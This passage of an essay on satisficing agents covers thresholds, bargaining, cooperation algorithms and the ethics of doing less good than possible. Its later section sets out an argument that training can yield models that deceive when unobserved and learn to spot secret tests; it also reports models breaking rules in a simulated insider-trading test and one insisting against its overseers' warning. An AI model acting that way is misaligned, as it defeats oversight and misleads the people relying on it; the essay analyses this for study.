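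Satisficing therefore makes the set of acceptable options stable only if few options lie close to the threshold. A designer who knows the options can sometimes arrange this. If no setting of the machine yields between 8.4 and 9.6 clips on average, errors below 0.6 don't change which settings meet a threshold of 9.

### What a tester can check in advance

An inspector can check that a setting yields nine clips by running the machine at that setting. To check that it is the best of 1,000 settings, she has to compare it with the other 999 or prove that none of them is better. Thresholds therefore have the advantage of being easier to check for any single choice the agent makes.

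She can also test the procedure before anyone relies on it. She can feed the agent options of known value on both sides of the threshold and see whether it sorts them correctly. If she shuffles the options and the choice changes, the agent is sensitive to order. She can also add small errors to the estimates and count how many options cross the threshold.

None of these tests can show that every acceptable option is harmless. If the agent picks at random and one of its 200 acceptable settings ruins the machine, 100 test runs have a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A tester would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the agent instead checks the settings in a fixed order, it may make the same safe choice in every test and a different one after someone updates the list.

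### Thresholds stated in words

All these tests assume that the threshold is a number in a program. People who work with language models often state the threshold in words, for example by telling a sales agent to recommend an upgrade if the price is reasonable for the customer. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how much the decisions of nine models depended on the wording of a task.

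Libert and colleagues wrote three scenarios, each ending in a single decision. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a new user asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent has instructions to send a link instead of answering. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, keeping every morally relevant fact and every number the same. They also varied the stakes, such as the price of the more expensive plan, over five levels and ran each combination 100 times.

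Rewording alone changed how often models took a given action, even at the same level of stakes. The largest change was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another. The largest change for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and for Mistral Large, the steadiest model, it was 46.

The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rate stayed level or moved mostly in one direction. Averaged over the five wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. This resembles a price threshold, though the threshold may shift with the wording.

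In the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models had average rates fairly close to 50 per cent. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produces opposite decisions about half the time. But they average over the wordings before computing this score, so a model that always says yes to some wordings and no to others would get the same score as one that picks yes or no at random.

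Libert and colleagues designed each dilemma so that both courses of action were defensible. The experiment therefore largely tests how models choose between acceptable options, which a satisficing threshold does not settle. They also ran clear versions, in which everyone involved, including whoever had authority, favoured the same action. In the data-policy scenario, GPT-5.4 was erratic in the ambiguous versions but made the right choice every time in the clear ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered the user's question in the ambiguous versions, but it made the right choice in only about 72 per cent of the clear ones. It sometimes insisted on answering even after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors, which suggests that consistent behaviour, though easier to predict, may also be harder to correct.

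An owner who tests a threshold stated in words with only one prompt therefore learns mainly how the model responds to that prompt. She should test several wordings and, where the quantity is a number, use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold. The model then only estimates the score, and she can measure how much rewording changes the estimate. The study does not show that a model's answers would vary as much with an explicit limit, such as $20 a month. It covers three scripted scenarios, and its main test used a single randomness setting for the models.

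That setting can matter as well. In a separate test that simulated insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest setting and 53.3 per cent at a moderately high one, while three other models did not break them at any setting.

### Bargaining with an agent whose threshold is known

Predictability, which has so far been good for the owner, can also help an opponent. Suppose one agent proposes how to split ten coins with a second, and neither gets anything if the second refuses. If the second agent is a satisficer that needs three coins, and the first knows this, the first will offer exactly three and keep seven. The trader who swaps an indifferent agent's paperclips down to its threshold also relies on knowing that threshold.

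But a maximiser does worse in this position. If it cares only about coins and there will be no further rounds, it accepts any offer above zero, so an opponent who knows this offers one coin. The satisficer gets three because the opponent believes it will refuse less. With a known threshold of six, it would get six. A high threshold is risky because the other side may have one too, and two agents that each need six of the ten coins can never agree.

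The satisficer could also keep its threshold secret. An opponent who thinks that any threshold between 0 and 10 is equally likely expects an offer of x to succeed with probability x/10, and so expects to keep

(10 − x) × x/10, which is highest at x = 5.

Keeping the threshold secret raises the satisficer's share from three coins to five. It also makes the agent harder to inspect, unless the owner can examine the threshold and opponents cannot. Even then, the secret seldom lasts through repeated dealings, since an opponent can lower its offer coin by coin until the agent refuses.

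Some satisficers adjust their threshold as they go. A common rule is

new threshold = λ × old threshold + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means slower adjustment. An opponent can exploit this by holding out. Suppose the agent starts with a threshold of five, λ is 0.9, and the opponent never offers more than one coin. After 16 refusals, the threshold has fallen below one and the agent accepts. Compared with an even split, the opponent has given up 80 coins and now gains four more per round, so it breaks even 20 rounds later. With λ = 0.99, holding out takes 161 rounds, and the opponent needs about 200 more to recover its losses. Slow adjustment therefore protects the agent in all but long relationships.

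### How adjustable thresholds can sustain cooperation

Slow adjustment also helps agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so if both choose their best reply, each gets 1.

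*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar et al., 1998) studies two satisficers who play this kind of game repeatedly. A player repeats its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level. Otherwise it may switch, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow recent payoffs, with occasional small random changes. The paper proves that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

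Suppose both aspirations start at 2. Mutual cooperation yields 3, so both players keep cooperating. If one defects, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, but the other gets 0 and will sooner or later defect as well. Both then get 1, which is below their aspirations, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time. If aspirations adjust quickly, this search can end too early. After ten rounds of mutual defection, an aspiration that started at 2 is still at 1.90 if λ is 0.99, but has dropped to 1.001 if λ is 0.5, so the payoff of 1 nearly meets it. If a pair gets stuck in mutual defection, a random rise in aspirations can start the search again.

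In *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001) found that cooperation also emerges under a broad range of conditions without the random changes, and that high starting aspirations make it more likely. In *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, Stimpson and Goodrich (2003) extended the method to larger groups. Each agent divides M units of a resource between its own project and a shared one. Payoffs are scaled so that everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes. In one two-agent version, a lone contributor who gives everything gets −0.25 and the free rider gets 1.25. A dissatisfied agent picks its next contribution at random. Aspirations start above the highest possible payoff and gradually fall, so the first outcome that satisfies both agents is usually full contribution by both.

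With two satisficing agents, the average payoff stayed high even when each had about twenty possible contributions. Agents using Q-learning mostly ended up contributing nothing. The satisficers' advantage shrank in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of choices, their average payoff approached 0.5, the payoff from contributing at random.

The satisficers need to know only their own actions and payoffs. They also have some protection against free riders. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that a satisficer will probably stop contributing if the other agents never contribute, though they concede that a coalition of clever agents could still manipulate a satisficer.

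Other studies suggest that a high starting aspiration helps only if it can come down. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* finds that when one outcome is best for everybody, satisficers almost certainly reach it if their aspirations start high enough. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* gives players fixed aspirations and lets dissatisfied players copy a neighbour. Moderate aspirations led to almost complete cooperation, while very high ones left players permanently dissatisfied and removed the benefit. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2021), each player's payoffs influenced its aspiration, but the outcome still depended on the starting aspiration.

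### S++ against machines and people

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of a satisficer in repeated games. Its best algorithm, S++, first uses the rules and payoffs of a game to compute a set of strategies. Some propose a particular way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who deviates, one maximises the worst-case payoff, and another learns from the partner's behaviour. S++ then repeats these steps.

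1. It estimates the highest payoff that each strategy could achieve.
2. It discards those that could not reach its current aspiration level.
3. It picks one of the rest by a satisficing rule and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration towards the average payoff from those rounds. With λ = 0.99, for example, ten rounds that average 1 lower an aspiration of 3 to 2.81.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms on 144 types of two-player game, each lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst case and survival in elimination tournaments. S++ came first or second on every measure at every length.

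| Algorithm | How it plays | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | satisfices among strategies that could meet its aspiration | 1.2 |
| Bully | pushes its partner into accepting less | 4.8 |
| S | satisfices without first discarding strategies | 6.4 |
| EEE | mostly uses the strategy with the best record, but sometimes explores | 9.1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | copies its partner but sometimes forgives | 15.3 |
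| Exp3 | tries to minimise regret | 17.2 |

EEE and Exp3 chose from the same set of strategies as S++, so the comparison favours S++'s way of selecting them. Once two copies of S++ had begun to cooperate, they seldom stopped, whereas other methods kept exploring or drifted away from cooperation. But S++ is only partly a satisficer, because it computes many of its strategies by optimisation and needs to know both players' payoffs.

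S++ also gives in to pressure. In the game of Chicken, where both players do worst if neither yields, it learned to yield to Bully because that was its best reply. In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff. But bullying is risky, and Bully ranked only 20th for worst-case performance in those games.

S++ found it harder to cooperate with people than with other algorithms. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and a human partner reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, though pairs of people also often failed to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version that can send and respond to preset messages, such as proposals, threats and praise. In the final study, 66 participants played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. Allowing messages doubled the rate of cooperation, both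 when two people played together and when a person played with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind of pair.

Crandall and colleagues attribute this last difference to human behaviour. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was well established, which usually left them worse off, and a sizable share broke promises. S# generates its messages from the strategy it is about to follow, so it typically does what it says. A human partner benefits more from hearing a plan that the agent then carries out than from knowing the agent's aspiration level, which changes during play.

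According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them. Cooperation also depends on the agent's policy. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which people exchanged messages with language-model agents before each round and knew they were dealing with machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less often with selfish agents or with agents that almost always cooperated.

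## May a machine do less good than it could?

An optimiser could accept the reasons given so far for stopping at good enough. Searching takes time, scores mislead, and an agent that pushes too hard may do damage. Moral philosophers have argued about a case where none of these reasons applies. The agent knows that one option would do more good than another and could take it just as easily, but it takes the lesser one.

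### Slote's defence of moderation

The American moral philosopher Michael Slote defended such choices in a 1984 paper and in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He started from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. In its usual form, an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. Slote still ranked consequences from better to worse, but held that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even if an alternative would have better ones.

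Satisficing agrees with some everyday judgements. John Turri's encyclopaedia entry *Satisficing* gives the example of donating to relief work. Giving fifty per cent is obviously better than giving five per cent, but common sense does not require the larger donation, so common-sense morality seems committed to satisficing.

Alexandra Couto, in a review of the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, explains Slote's position with the example of Kate, who declines chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. If Kate is watching her weight or wants to get back to work, she is giving up a little pleasure for something else, as a maximiser would. Slote also defends her if eating the chocolates would have no downside and she knows she would enjoy them. He thinks declining them is reasonable and shows the virtue of moderation.

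Couto tests this by replacing the chocolates with pills that contain knowledge. Kate prizes geographical knowledge, but she picks a pill with 6 units over an equally convenient pill with 12. Few people would call her moderation a virtue. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, a chapter of the same collection, Thomas Hurka likewise finds satisficing more appealing for subjective values than for objective ones such as developing one's talents. He finds it implausible that the duty to develop a talent ends at some level of achievement. If anything, he thinks, people with more talent have a stronger duty.

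Kate is also entitled to refuse the chocolates because the good she forgoes is her own. When a machine allocating medicine or rescue boats does less good than it could, other people bear the loss, so its moderation is harder to admire.

### Ten people or eight

Suppose a coastguard's dispatch program has one boat to send to a sinking ferry. The boat will save ten people if it takes the north channel, but only eight of those ten if it takes the south channel. Both trips take the same time and fuel, and the program has already calculated both results with certainty. It is set to treat any route that saves at least eight people as good enough.

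A simple satisficing theory permits either route. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who replied to Slote in 1984, asked what reason could favour the lesser of two known options that are equally easy. That eight is enough is no such reason, because ten is enough as well. A satisficer can answer that a permission doesn't need a reason and that the program is not at fault whichever way it sends the boat, but the families of the two people left in the water could fairly ask for more justification than that.

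Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) raises a more damaging objection. Suppose the boat is already in the north channel and will save all ten people if the program does nothing, but the program orders it into the south channel, where it saves eight. Saving eight meets the threshold, so the simple theory permits the order, even though its only effect is that two people drown. Bradley formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and argues that they all let an agent bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

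Defining the threshold differently doesn't help. An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of good, while a comparative one is a share of the best result available. At 80 per cent of the best, the comparative threshold for the ferry is again eight. In a larger disaster, where the boat could save a hundred people, a machine could meet the comparative threshold while letting 20 drown, and the absolute one while letting 92 drown.

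A rule against doing worse than inaction would forbid the order to turn south. It would not settle the original choice, because doing nothing would save nobody and either channel would be better. A tie-breaker that picks the better of two options requiring equal sacrifice resolves both cases. But the threshold then matters only when the better option requires more sacrifice, so the repairs to Slote's theory focus on sacrifice.

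### A limit on effort instead of outcomes

In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell limits the burden an agent must accept and sets no level of good that counts as enough. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself.

Chappell uses "burden" to mean the willpower an act requires, not the loss of money or comfort. In his first case, you could save many lives by donating a certain share of your savings, which you have never thought of doing. In the second, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and woke to find the transfer scheduled. The donation costs the same in both cases, but letting the transfer go ahead takes much less effort than deciding to make it. Chappell concludes that morality demands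 less of you in the second case.

Suppose a volunteer lifeboat pilot can choose among five plans, and the most effort morality can require of her is 5 on some scale.

| Plan | People saved | Effort | Outcome threshold of 8 | Chappell's rule, effort ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ashore | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| South channel | 8 | 3 | permissible | wrong, because the north channel takes no more effort |
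| North channel | 10 | 3 | permissible | permissible |
| Through the storm, then south | 11 | 9 | permissible | wrong, because going north takes no more effort |
| Through the storm, then north | 12 | 9 | permissible | permissible, and more than duty requires |

Chappell's rule handles Bradley's case too. Ordering the boat away from ten people spares nobody any effort, so nothing excuses it.

Chappell sets the ceiling for each person at the effort they need to act with enough concern for others to avoid deserving blame. It is higher for a selfish person, who has more to overcome. In his example, it falls to a quarter of its former level once the person becomes more caring. A selfish agent therefore can't use the difficulty of being decent as an excuse.

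Bradley had already argued that bringing personal sacrifice into the theory does not save it, and Chappell's version also has awkward cases. Chappell describes someone resisting an urge to pop a child's bubble when a fundraiser asks for a last-minute donation to a very effective project. If the person has only enough willpower to donate, the rule permits popping the bubble, and Chappell accepts this. The same reasoning could permit worse harms. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) makes this kind of objection to views on which effort determines what is good enough.

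If a dispatch program replaces the pilot, every entry in the effort column becomes zero. Only the last plan is then permissible, because it saves the most people and none of the plans takes any effort. The theory therefore requires a machine to do the most good it can, even though it was designed to excuse people from doing so.

Chappell accepts the same result for a person. In his example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. He can save either five strangers or his best friend, and he feels no resistance to saving the strangers, although he knows he will be devastated when the drug wears off. Assuming that saving the five is morally best, Chappell holds that Adam must do it while he is in this "coldly robotic state", because the pill has removed the ordinary human weakness that he could otherwise plead as an excuse.

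*When Enough Is Not Enough* rejects both Slote's threshold on good and Chappell's on burden, and proposes that the ratio of good to burden be high enough. For the pilot, the north channel saves 3.3 people per unit of effort and the last plan saves 1.3. Taken literally, this rule would let a machine stop after one rescue, because its burden is almost zero and the ratio is therefore enormous. It would be odd to require less of an agent because helping is easy for it, so a ratio meant to protect burdened people gives a machine's designer little guidance.

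### Why Dreier allows satisficing only in ethics

James Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, denies that a rational agent can satisfice about its own good. In one of his examples, Hannah, like Simon's house seller, takes the first bid above a sum she fixed in advance. She can't wait for bids indefinitely, so a defender of maximising can explain her choice. Dreier finds that this is true of all the examples in the literature.

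Couto says his argument comes from decision theory, which infers an agent's utilities from its preferences. If Hannah really preferred a lower price, all things considered, that price would by definition have the higher utility for her, so she would still be maximising utility by choosing it.

Dreier thinks that ethics leaves room for satisficing because it contains two competing perspectives, the saint's and the dutiful person's. An act can fall short of what a saint would do and still satisfy duty. Rationality has no second perspective, because it consists in appreciating whatever reasons one has.

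The first half of Dreier's argument applies to machines only in part, because engineers define a machine's score before it makes any choices, so a program can choose an option with a lower score. The second half is a greater problem for anyone defending a satisficing machine. Dreier's defence of ethical satisficing relies on the dutiful person having reasons of her own that compete with other people's good, which is why she falls short of the saint. A dispatch program, as engineers and philosophers usually conceive of it, has no such reasons.

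### What could still justify saving eight

People usually defend human satisficing by arguing that morality may not demand everything of someone with a life of their own. The objection Chappell takes most seriously is of this kind: his rule seems to forbid training for a marathon or practising an instrument, since the same willpower could go to a moral cause. He replies that devoting every effort to moral goals for a whole lifetime would be extremely hard, but he accepts that anyone who would find it no harder than the alternative ought to do it. That description fits machines well, unless they turn out to have interests that count morally.

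People may still drown while the program searches for a better plan. Others may also need the boat. If sending it north saves two more ferry passengers but leaves three sailors to drown elsewhere, the south channel is again the better choice. A maximiser that took the delay and the sailors into account would choose the same way, so these considerations justify saving eight passengers only because the program can then do no better.

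Uncertainty about what is good can go deeper, because there may be no best option. Suppose one plan saves ten people and the other saves eight and keeps an island's only ambulance boat on duty all night. If the boat and the two extra lives can't be compared on a common scale, a satisficer can treat both plans as satisfactory and pick either. David Schmidtz has suggested something similar about options too different in kind to rank. Couto objects that the satisficing principle is then redundant, since nobody could have optimised anyway. She is right if the agent merely has to pick something. But a machine can often leave the choice to a person, and there may be reasons for it to do so even when one option is better.

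### The choices of the people a machine serves

A woman lets an agent manage her savings of £20,000. According to the common-sense judgement that Turri reports, it is acceptable for her to give away £1,000, although £10,000 would do more good. An agent that had to do as much good as it could would give at least £10,000. Although the agent has no life of its own to protect, the woman does, and the money is hers. The agent is therefore right to give £1,000 because she chose that sum, even though it could do more good by giving more.

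Chappell's sleepwalking example shows how an agent might bypass a donor's choice without forcing her, by scheduling the larger donation and letting her cancel it. On his account, leaving the transfer alone may take so little effort that she is now morally required to do so, although she was not required to set it up. Whether she may give less would then depend on the default the agent chose.

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) also argues that people have a claim to weigh reasons, make exceptions and have the final say over their own conduct, for which they answer afterwards. On its account, artefacts by default have no such claim, and human oversight exists to keep a machine's important actions answerable to human judgement. If this is right, a machine has no excuse of its own for doing less good than it could, and no authority to do more than people have agreed to.

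This is a reason to limit what a machine decides, but a threshold on results doesn't do that. The dispatch program can save ten people by using the north channel without overriding anyone. If it settles for eight and doesn't tell the duty officer that ten were possible, it has made a decision that belonged to her. She keeps her authority if the program shows her both routes or the coastguard has already approved a rule for such cases.

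### Wanting the best and building a satisficer

Someone who holds that only the best outcome is right can still install a satisficing procedure, because the standard for judging a choice need not be the method of making it. Suppose the coastguard's charts are unreliable. Whenever they show an untried route saving ten people, there is a one in four chance that the boat runs aground and saves nobody. These routes save 7.5 people on average, while a familiar route saves eight every time. A program that picks the route with the highest predicted number will therefore save fewer people on average than one that takes the first familiar route expected to save at least eight.

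The advantage would disappear if fewer than one in five of the promising routes failed, or if the program could correct its predictions for the failure rate. On a day when the untried route was clear, someone who accepts the maximising standard has to say that the program chose wrongly, but she can still think it was the right program to install.

Chappell thinks maximising correctly describes what an agent has most reason to do, while satisficing describes what is permissible in the sense connected with blame. It makes little sense to blame a dispatch program, but we can blame the people who built it. They have lives of their own, so the defence from demandingness applies to them. Perhaps morality can't require an engineer to give up a year of evenings to raise the average number of people saved from 8 to 8.1. But a tie-breaker that prefers ten rescues to eight when both take the same effort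 might take an afternoon to write, and leaving it out would show little concern for the two people who drown.

### Acts that no result can justify

Unlike a threshold for how good results must be, a side constraint forbids certain acts however good their results. In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), Peter Vallentyne argues that morality includes such constraints, so the act with the most valuable consequences is sometimes wrong.

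Suppose the dispatch program could save ten people by sending a false distress call that tricks a fishing crew into sailing to the area. The table compares a threshold, a constraint against deception, and two penalties that designers might instead subtract from the score.

| Plan | People saved | Threshold of 8 | Constraint against deception | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
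|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False distress call | 10 | accepts | forbids | 9 | 7 |
| Lifeboat alone | 8 | accepts | allows | 8 | 8 |
| Small inflatable alone | 6 | rejects | allows | 6 | 6 |

The threshold permits the false call. It can even require it, since if the honest plans saved at most seven people, only the false call would pass. The paperclip agent was in the same position when it seized all the wire because quiet work was too unreliable. The constraint forbids the call in every case but doesn't settle how many people to save, so the designers need a second rule. If that rule is to maximise within the constraint, the program sends the lifeboat.

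With a penalty of 3, the program also sends the lifeboat, but it has no rule against deception, though someone watching might think it did. If the false call would save twelve people, the call scores 12 − 3 = 9 and the program makes it. The penalty only lowers the score of a deceptive act, so the program still deceives whenever the gain is large enough.

### Norms that training turns into prices

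In September 2026, Baum and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning turns norms into penalties of this kind, which apply only where someone might notice. Training affects a model through the scores its behaviour earns, and developers can score only what they observe. A model trained on the norm "never send a false distress call" therefore learns a penalty for sending one when somebody may be checking. Suppose the false call saves two more people than the honest plan, the penalty is equivalent to 20 lives, and the chance that anyone notices is p. The expected penalty is 20p lives, so an agent that maximises its expected score deceives the crew whenever p is below 10 per cent.

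The argument compares a policy that never makes a false call with one that makes a false call only when it judges that nobody will check. During training, the second policy always recognises that somebody will check, so the two behave identically in every scored episode and earn the same scores. No training method that uses only those scores can favour the honest policy. Secret tests don't remove the problem, because once testers score situations that look unsupervised, the second policy can learn to recognise those tests too.

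Baum and colleagues add that developers repeatedly look for failures and train against the ones they find. The failures they miss remain, so this process selects for models that pass the checks, whether or not they comply elsewhere. Baum and colleagues don't think written rules solve the problem, because training uses the same scores to shape how a model responds to those rules.

The argument limits what developers can learn from behaviour, but it does not show that actual models comply only when watched. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on which policies the training method tends to find. A preference for simple policies favours the honest one, which does not require detecting whether anyone is checking. However, pretrained models can already recognise many kinds of context, which makes the policy of complying only when watched easier to learn.

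An agent taught a threshold by reward may fail to learn it as intended, as with any other norm. If it is penalised for every clip beyond the ninth, it may learn only that extra clips bring a penalty while someone is counting. Designers who write the threshold into the procedure itself, as in the earlier satisficing designs, don't rely on the agent having learned it.

Baum and colleagues likewise want the most important prohibitions outside the trained model, in a separate layer that makes the forbidden actions unavailable. If the dispatch program has no access to the distress channel, it can't send a false call, even if it estimates that it wouldn't be caught. This works for actions that designers can list in advance, but it wouldn't stop the program from sending the fishing crew a true but misleading weather report over a channel it needs for its ordinary work. For norms that someone has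 to interpret case by case, such as a norm against misleading people, Baum and colleagues concede that designers may still have to rely on something like a good disposition in the model, with people overseeing it.

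## Which value judgements are built into the procedure and the threshold?

Removing the dispatch program's access to the distress channel rules out some plans, but the program still has to choose among the rest. When several groups of people need the same boat, any rule for choosing, whether satisficing or optimising, will favour some groups over others.

### Three villages and one clinic

Suppose a health service uses a machine to plan the weekly rounds of a mobile clinic that serves three villages of equal size. Two are close together and the third is at the end of a long road, so every trip there takes time the clinic could have spent open. The machine has three workable plans, with these opening hours per week.

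| Plan | First village | Second village | Third village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

A machine that maximises the total picks A, and one that maximises the hours of the worst-served village picks B. If the machine instead accepts any option that meets a threshold of hours for each village, a threshold of 1 allows all three options, 5 allows B and C, 6 allows only B, and 7 allows none. These machines have the same facts about the villages and the road, and differ only in their instructions.

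Applying the threshold to each village separately protects the third village, which satisficing alone does not do. If the threshold applied to the total instead, a threshold of 18 would allow all three plans, and one of 20 would allow only A.

### Trading one village's hours for another's

Moving from C to A takes four hours a week from the third village and gives three to each of the other two, a net gain of two hours. This total counts a clinic hour as worth the same in every village. That is a debatable moral judgement, since a village's first hour probably matters more than its tenth.

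The designers could give the third village extra weight. If each of its hours counts as much as w hours elsewhere, the plans score

A: 20 + w, B: 12 + 6w, C: 14 + 5w.

Plan A scores highest if w is below 1.5, plan C if it is between 1.5 and 2, and plan B if it is above 2. Whoever sets w can therefore make the maximiser choose any of the three plans.

A threshold of 5 hours for each village means that no gain to one village, however large, can make up for a shortfall in another. It would rule out a plan that gave the near villages 50 hours each and the third village 4.9. A designer who finds that absurd must believe that large enough gains can outweigh a small shortfall, and should probably use weights instead.

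### Does anything count above the threshold?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that if everyone does, it doesn't matter morally in itself whether some have more than others. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) separates two claims in this doctrine of sufficiency. The positive thesis is that each person should have enough to escape deprivation. The negative thesis is that no further distributive principle, such as equality or priority for the worse off, applies. Casal notes that few authors reject the positive thesis entirely, but she thinks there are decisive objections to combining it with the negative thesis within a single generation.

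The choice of threshold creates a problem for the negative thesis. If one hour a week is enough, plan A is beyond criticism even though two villages get ten times as much as the third. If the threshold is very high, the clinic may have to spend all its spare time bringing one remote hamlet up to that level, while everyone else gives up benefits that would have taken little time to provide.

A machine whose only criterion is a threshold for each village ignores any hours above it, whether or not its designers agree with Frankfurt. With a threshold of 5, it is indifferent between giving the villages 5, 5 and 5 hours and giving them 10, 10 and 5. Frankfurt's doctrine does not require this waste, because it allows other goals once everyone has enough. If the machine first makes sure every village has five hours and then maximises the total, it picks C.

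Timmer (2021) describes the shift thesis, a milder alternative to the negative thesis. It holds that something changes once people have enough, but further benefits can still matter. For example, the designers could count the first five hours in each village in full and later hours at a quarter. A then scores 13.5, B 15.75 and C 16, so a machine that maximises this score picks C. If later hours count for more than two-thirds, A scores highest again. This maximiser's objective contains a threshold, but the designers had to decide how much hours above it are worth.

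### Who bears the risk

A threshold of five hours on average would also allow a plan that gave the third village 25 hours one week in five and nothing in the other four. A village whose patients had only minor injuries might manage, but one with a diabetic patient might not. The health service could instead require at least four hours in nine weeks out of ten. It would then have to justify letting the people at the end of the road go without in the tenth week.

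The designer of a quantilizer makes a similar decision when choosing q. The limit of 1/q on the growth of hidden harm holds for any kind of harm, so it holds for the harm to each village separately. Suppose the drivers' present habits cause 1 unit of hidden harm a year in each near village and 5 in the third. With q = 0.1, the limits are 10, 10 and 50 units a year. The third village, which already suffers the most harm, may therefore face the largest increase, even if the other two get most of the benefit from a higher score.

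### What counts as normal

The limit that keeps rare harmful actions rare also restricts rare good ones. Suppose the quantilizer's base distribution copies the drivers' choices, and they have followed a plan like B one week in 50. With q = 0.5, the agent can follow it at most one week in 25, even if plan B scores highest. If the drivers have never gone to the third village, the agent won't either.

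A designer who uses the drivers' log as the base distribution therefore in effect endorses their habits, at least as a starting point. The log may not record why they avoided the road. It may have been dangerous, in which case the agent is right to be wary of it, or the drivers may have skipped it because nobody in the third village had ever complained. A designer who knows the reason can correct the distribution, for example by asking the drivers to include B more often, but then has to defend the corrected version as safe.

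### Choosing between B and C

A threshold of 5 still leaves the clinic with a choice between B and C. If the machine takes the first acceptable plan in its list, whoever put the list in order makes that choice, probably without knowing it. If it takes the least unusual plan, it favours the villages that the drivers already favour. A random choice can also favour some villages, because it gives an equal chance to each plan rather than to each village. If the software has generated nine slight variants of C and one of B, the third village has a one in ten chance of its sixth hour.

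Dima and colleagues propose using safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans, which is sensible where all of those plans treat people alike. In the clinic's case, the third village could lose an hour a week if the agent prefers to stay close to past behaviour, so choosing a plan for safety also affects how time is distributed among the villages.

### Why a cut-off is never purely technical

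Even if officials made these decisions, engineers would still have to judge whether a plan really provides five hours. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that factual questions like this also involve values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

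A short calculation shows the connection. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis, *b* the cost of rejecting a true one, and *p* the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a and rejecting has one of p × b, so accepting is better when

p > a / (a + b).

If passing a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the inspector should require 99.9 per cent confidence that a batch is safe before passing it. For belt buckles, if passing a bad batch is only three times as bad as scrapping a good one, 75 per cent is enough. The inspector can use evidence to estimate the probability that a batch is safe, but not to decide how bad a death is compared with a wasted batch.

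Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. When a study of a given size tests whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, a stricter test of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to underregulation, which harms people's health. A larger study could reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

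Douglas also found such judgements well before the final cut-off. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The 1990 review was done at the request of the paper industry by seven experts, who settled their disagreements by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after their review. A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless makes the chemical look safer, and officials who see only the totals cannot correct for this. The same can happen when people label examples to train a machine's scoring model. If they count a doubtful clinic visit as successful, the machine may report five adequate hours where stricter labelling would have led it to report four.

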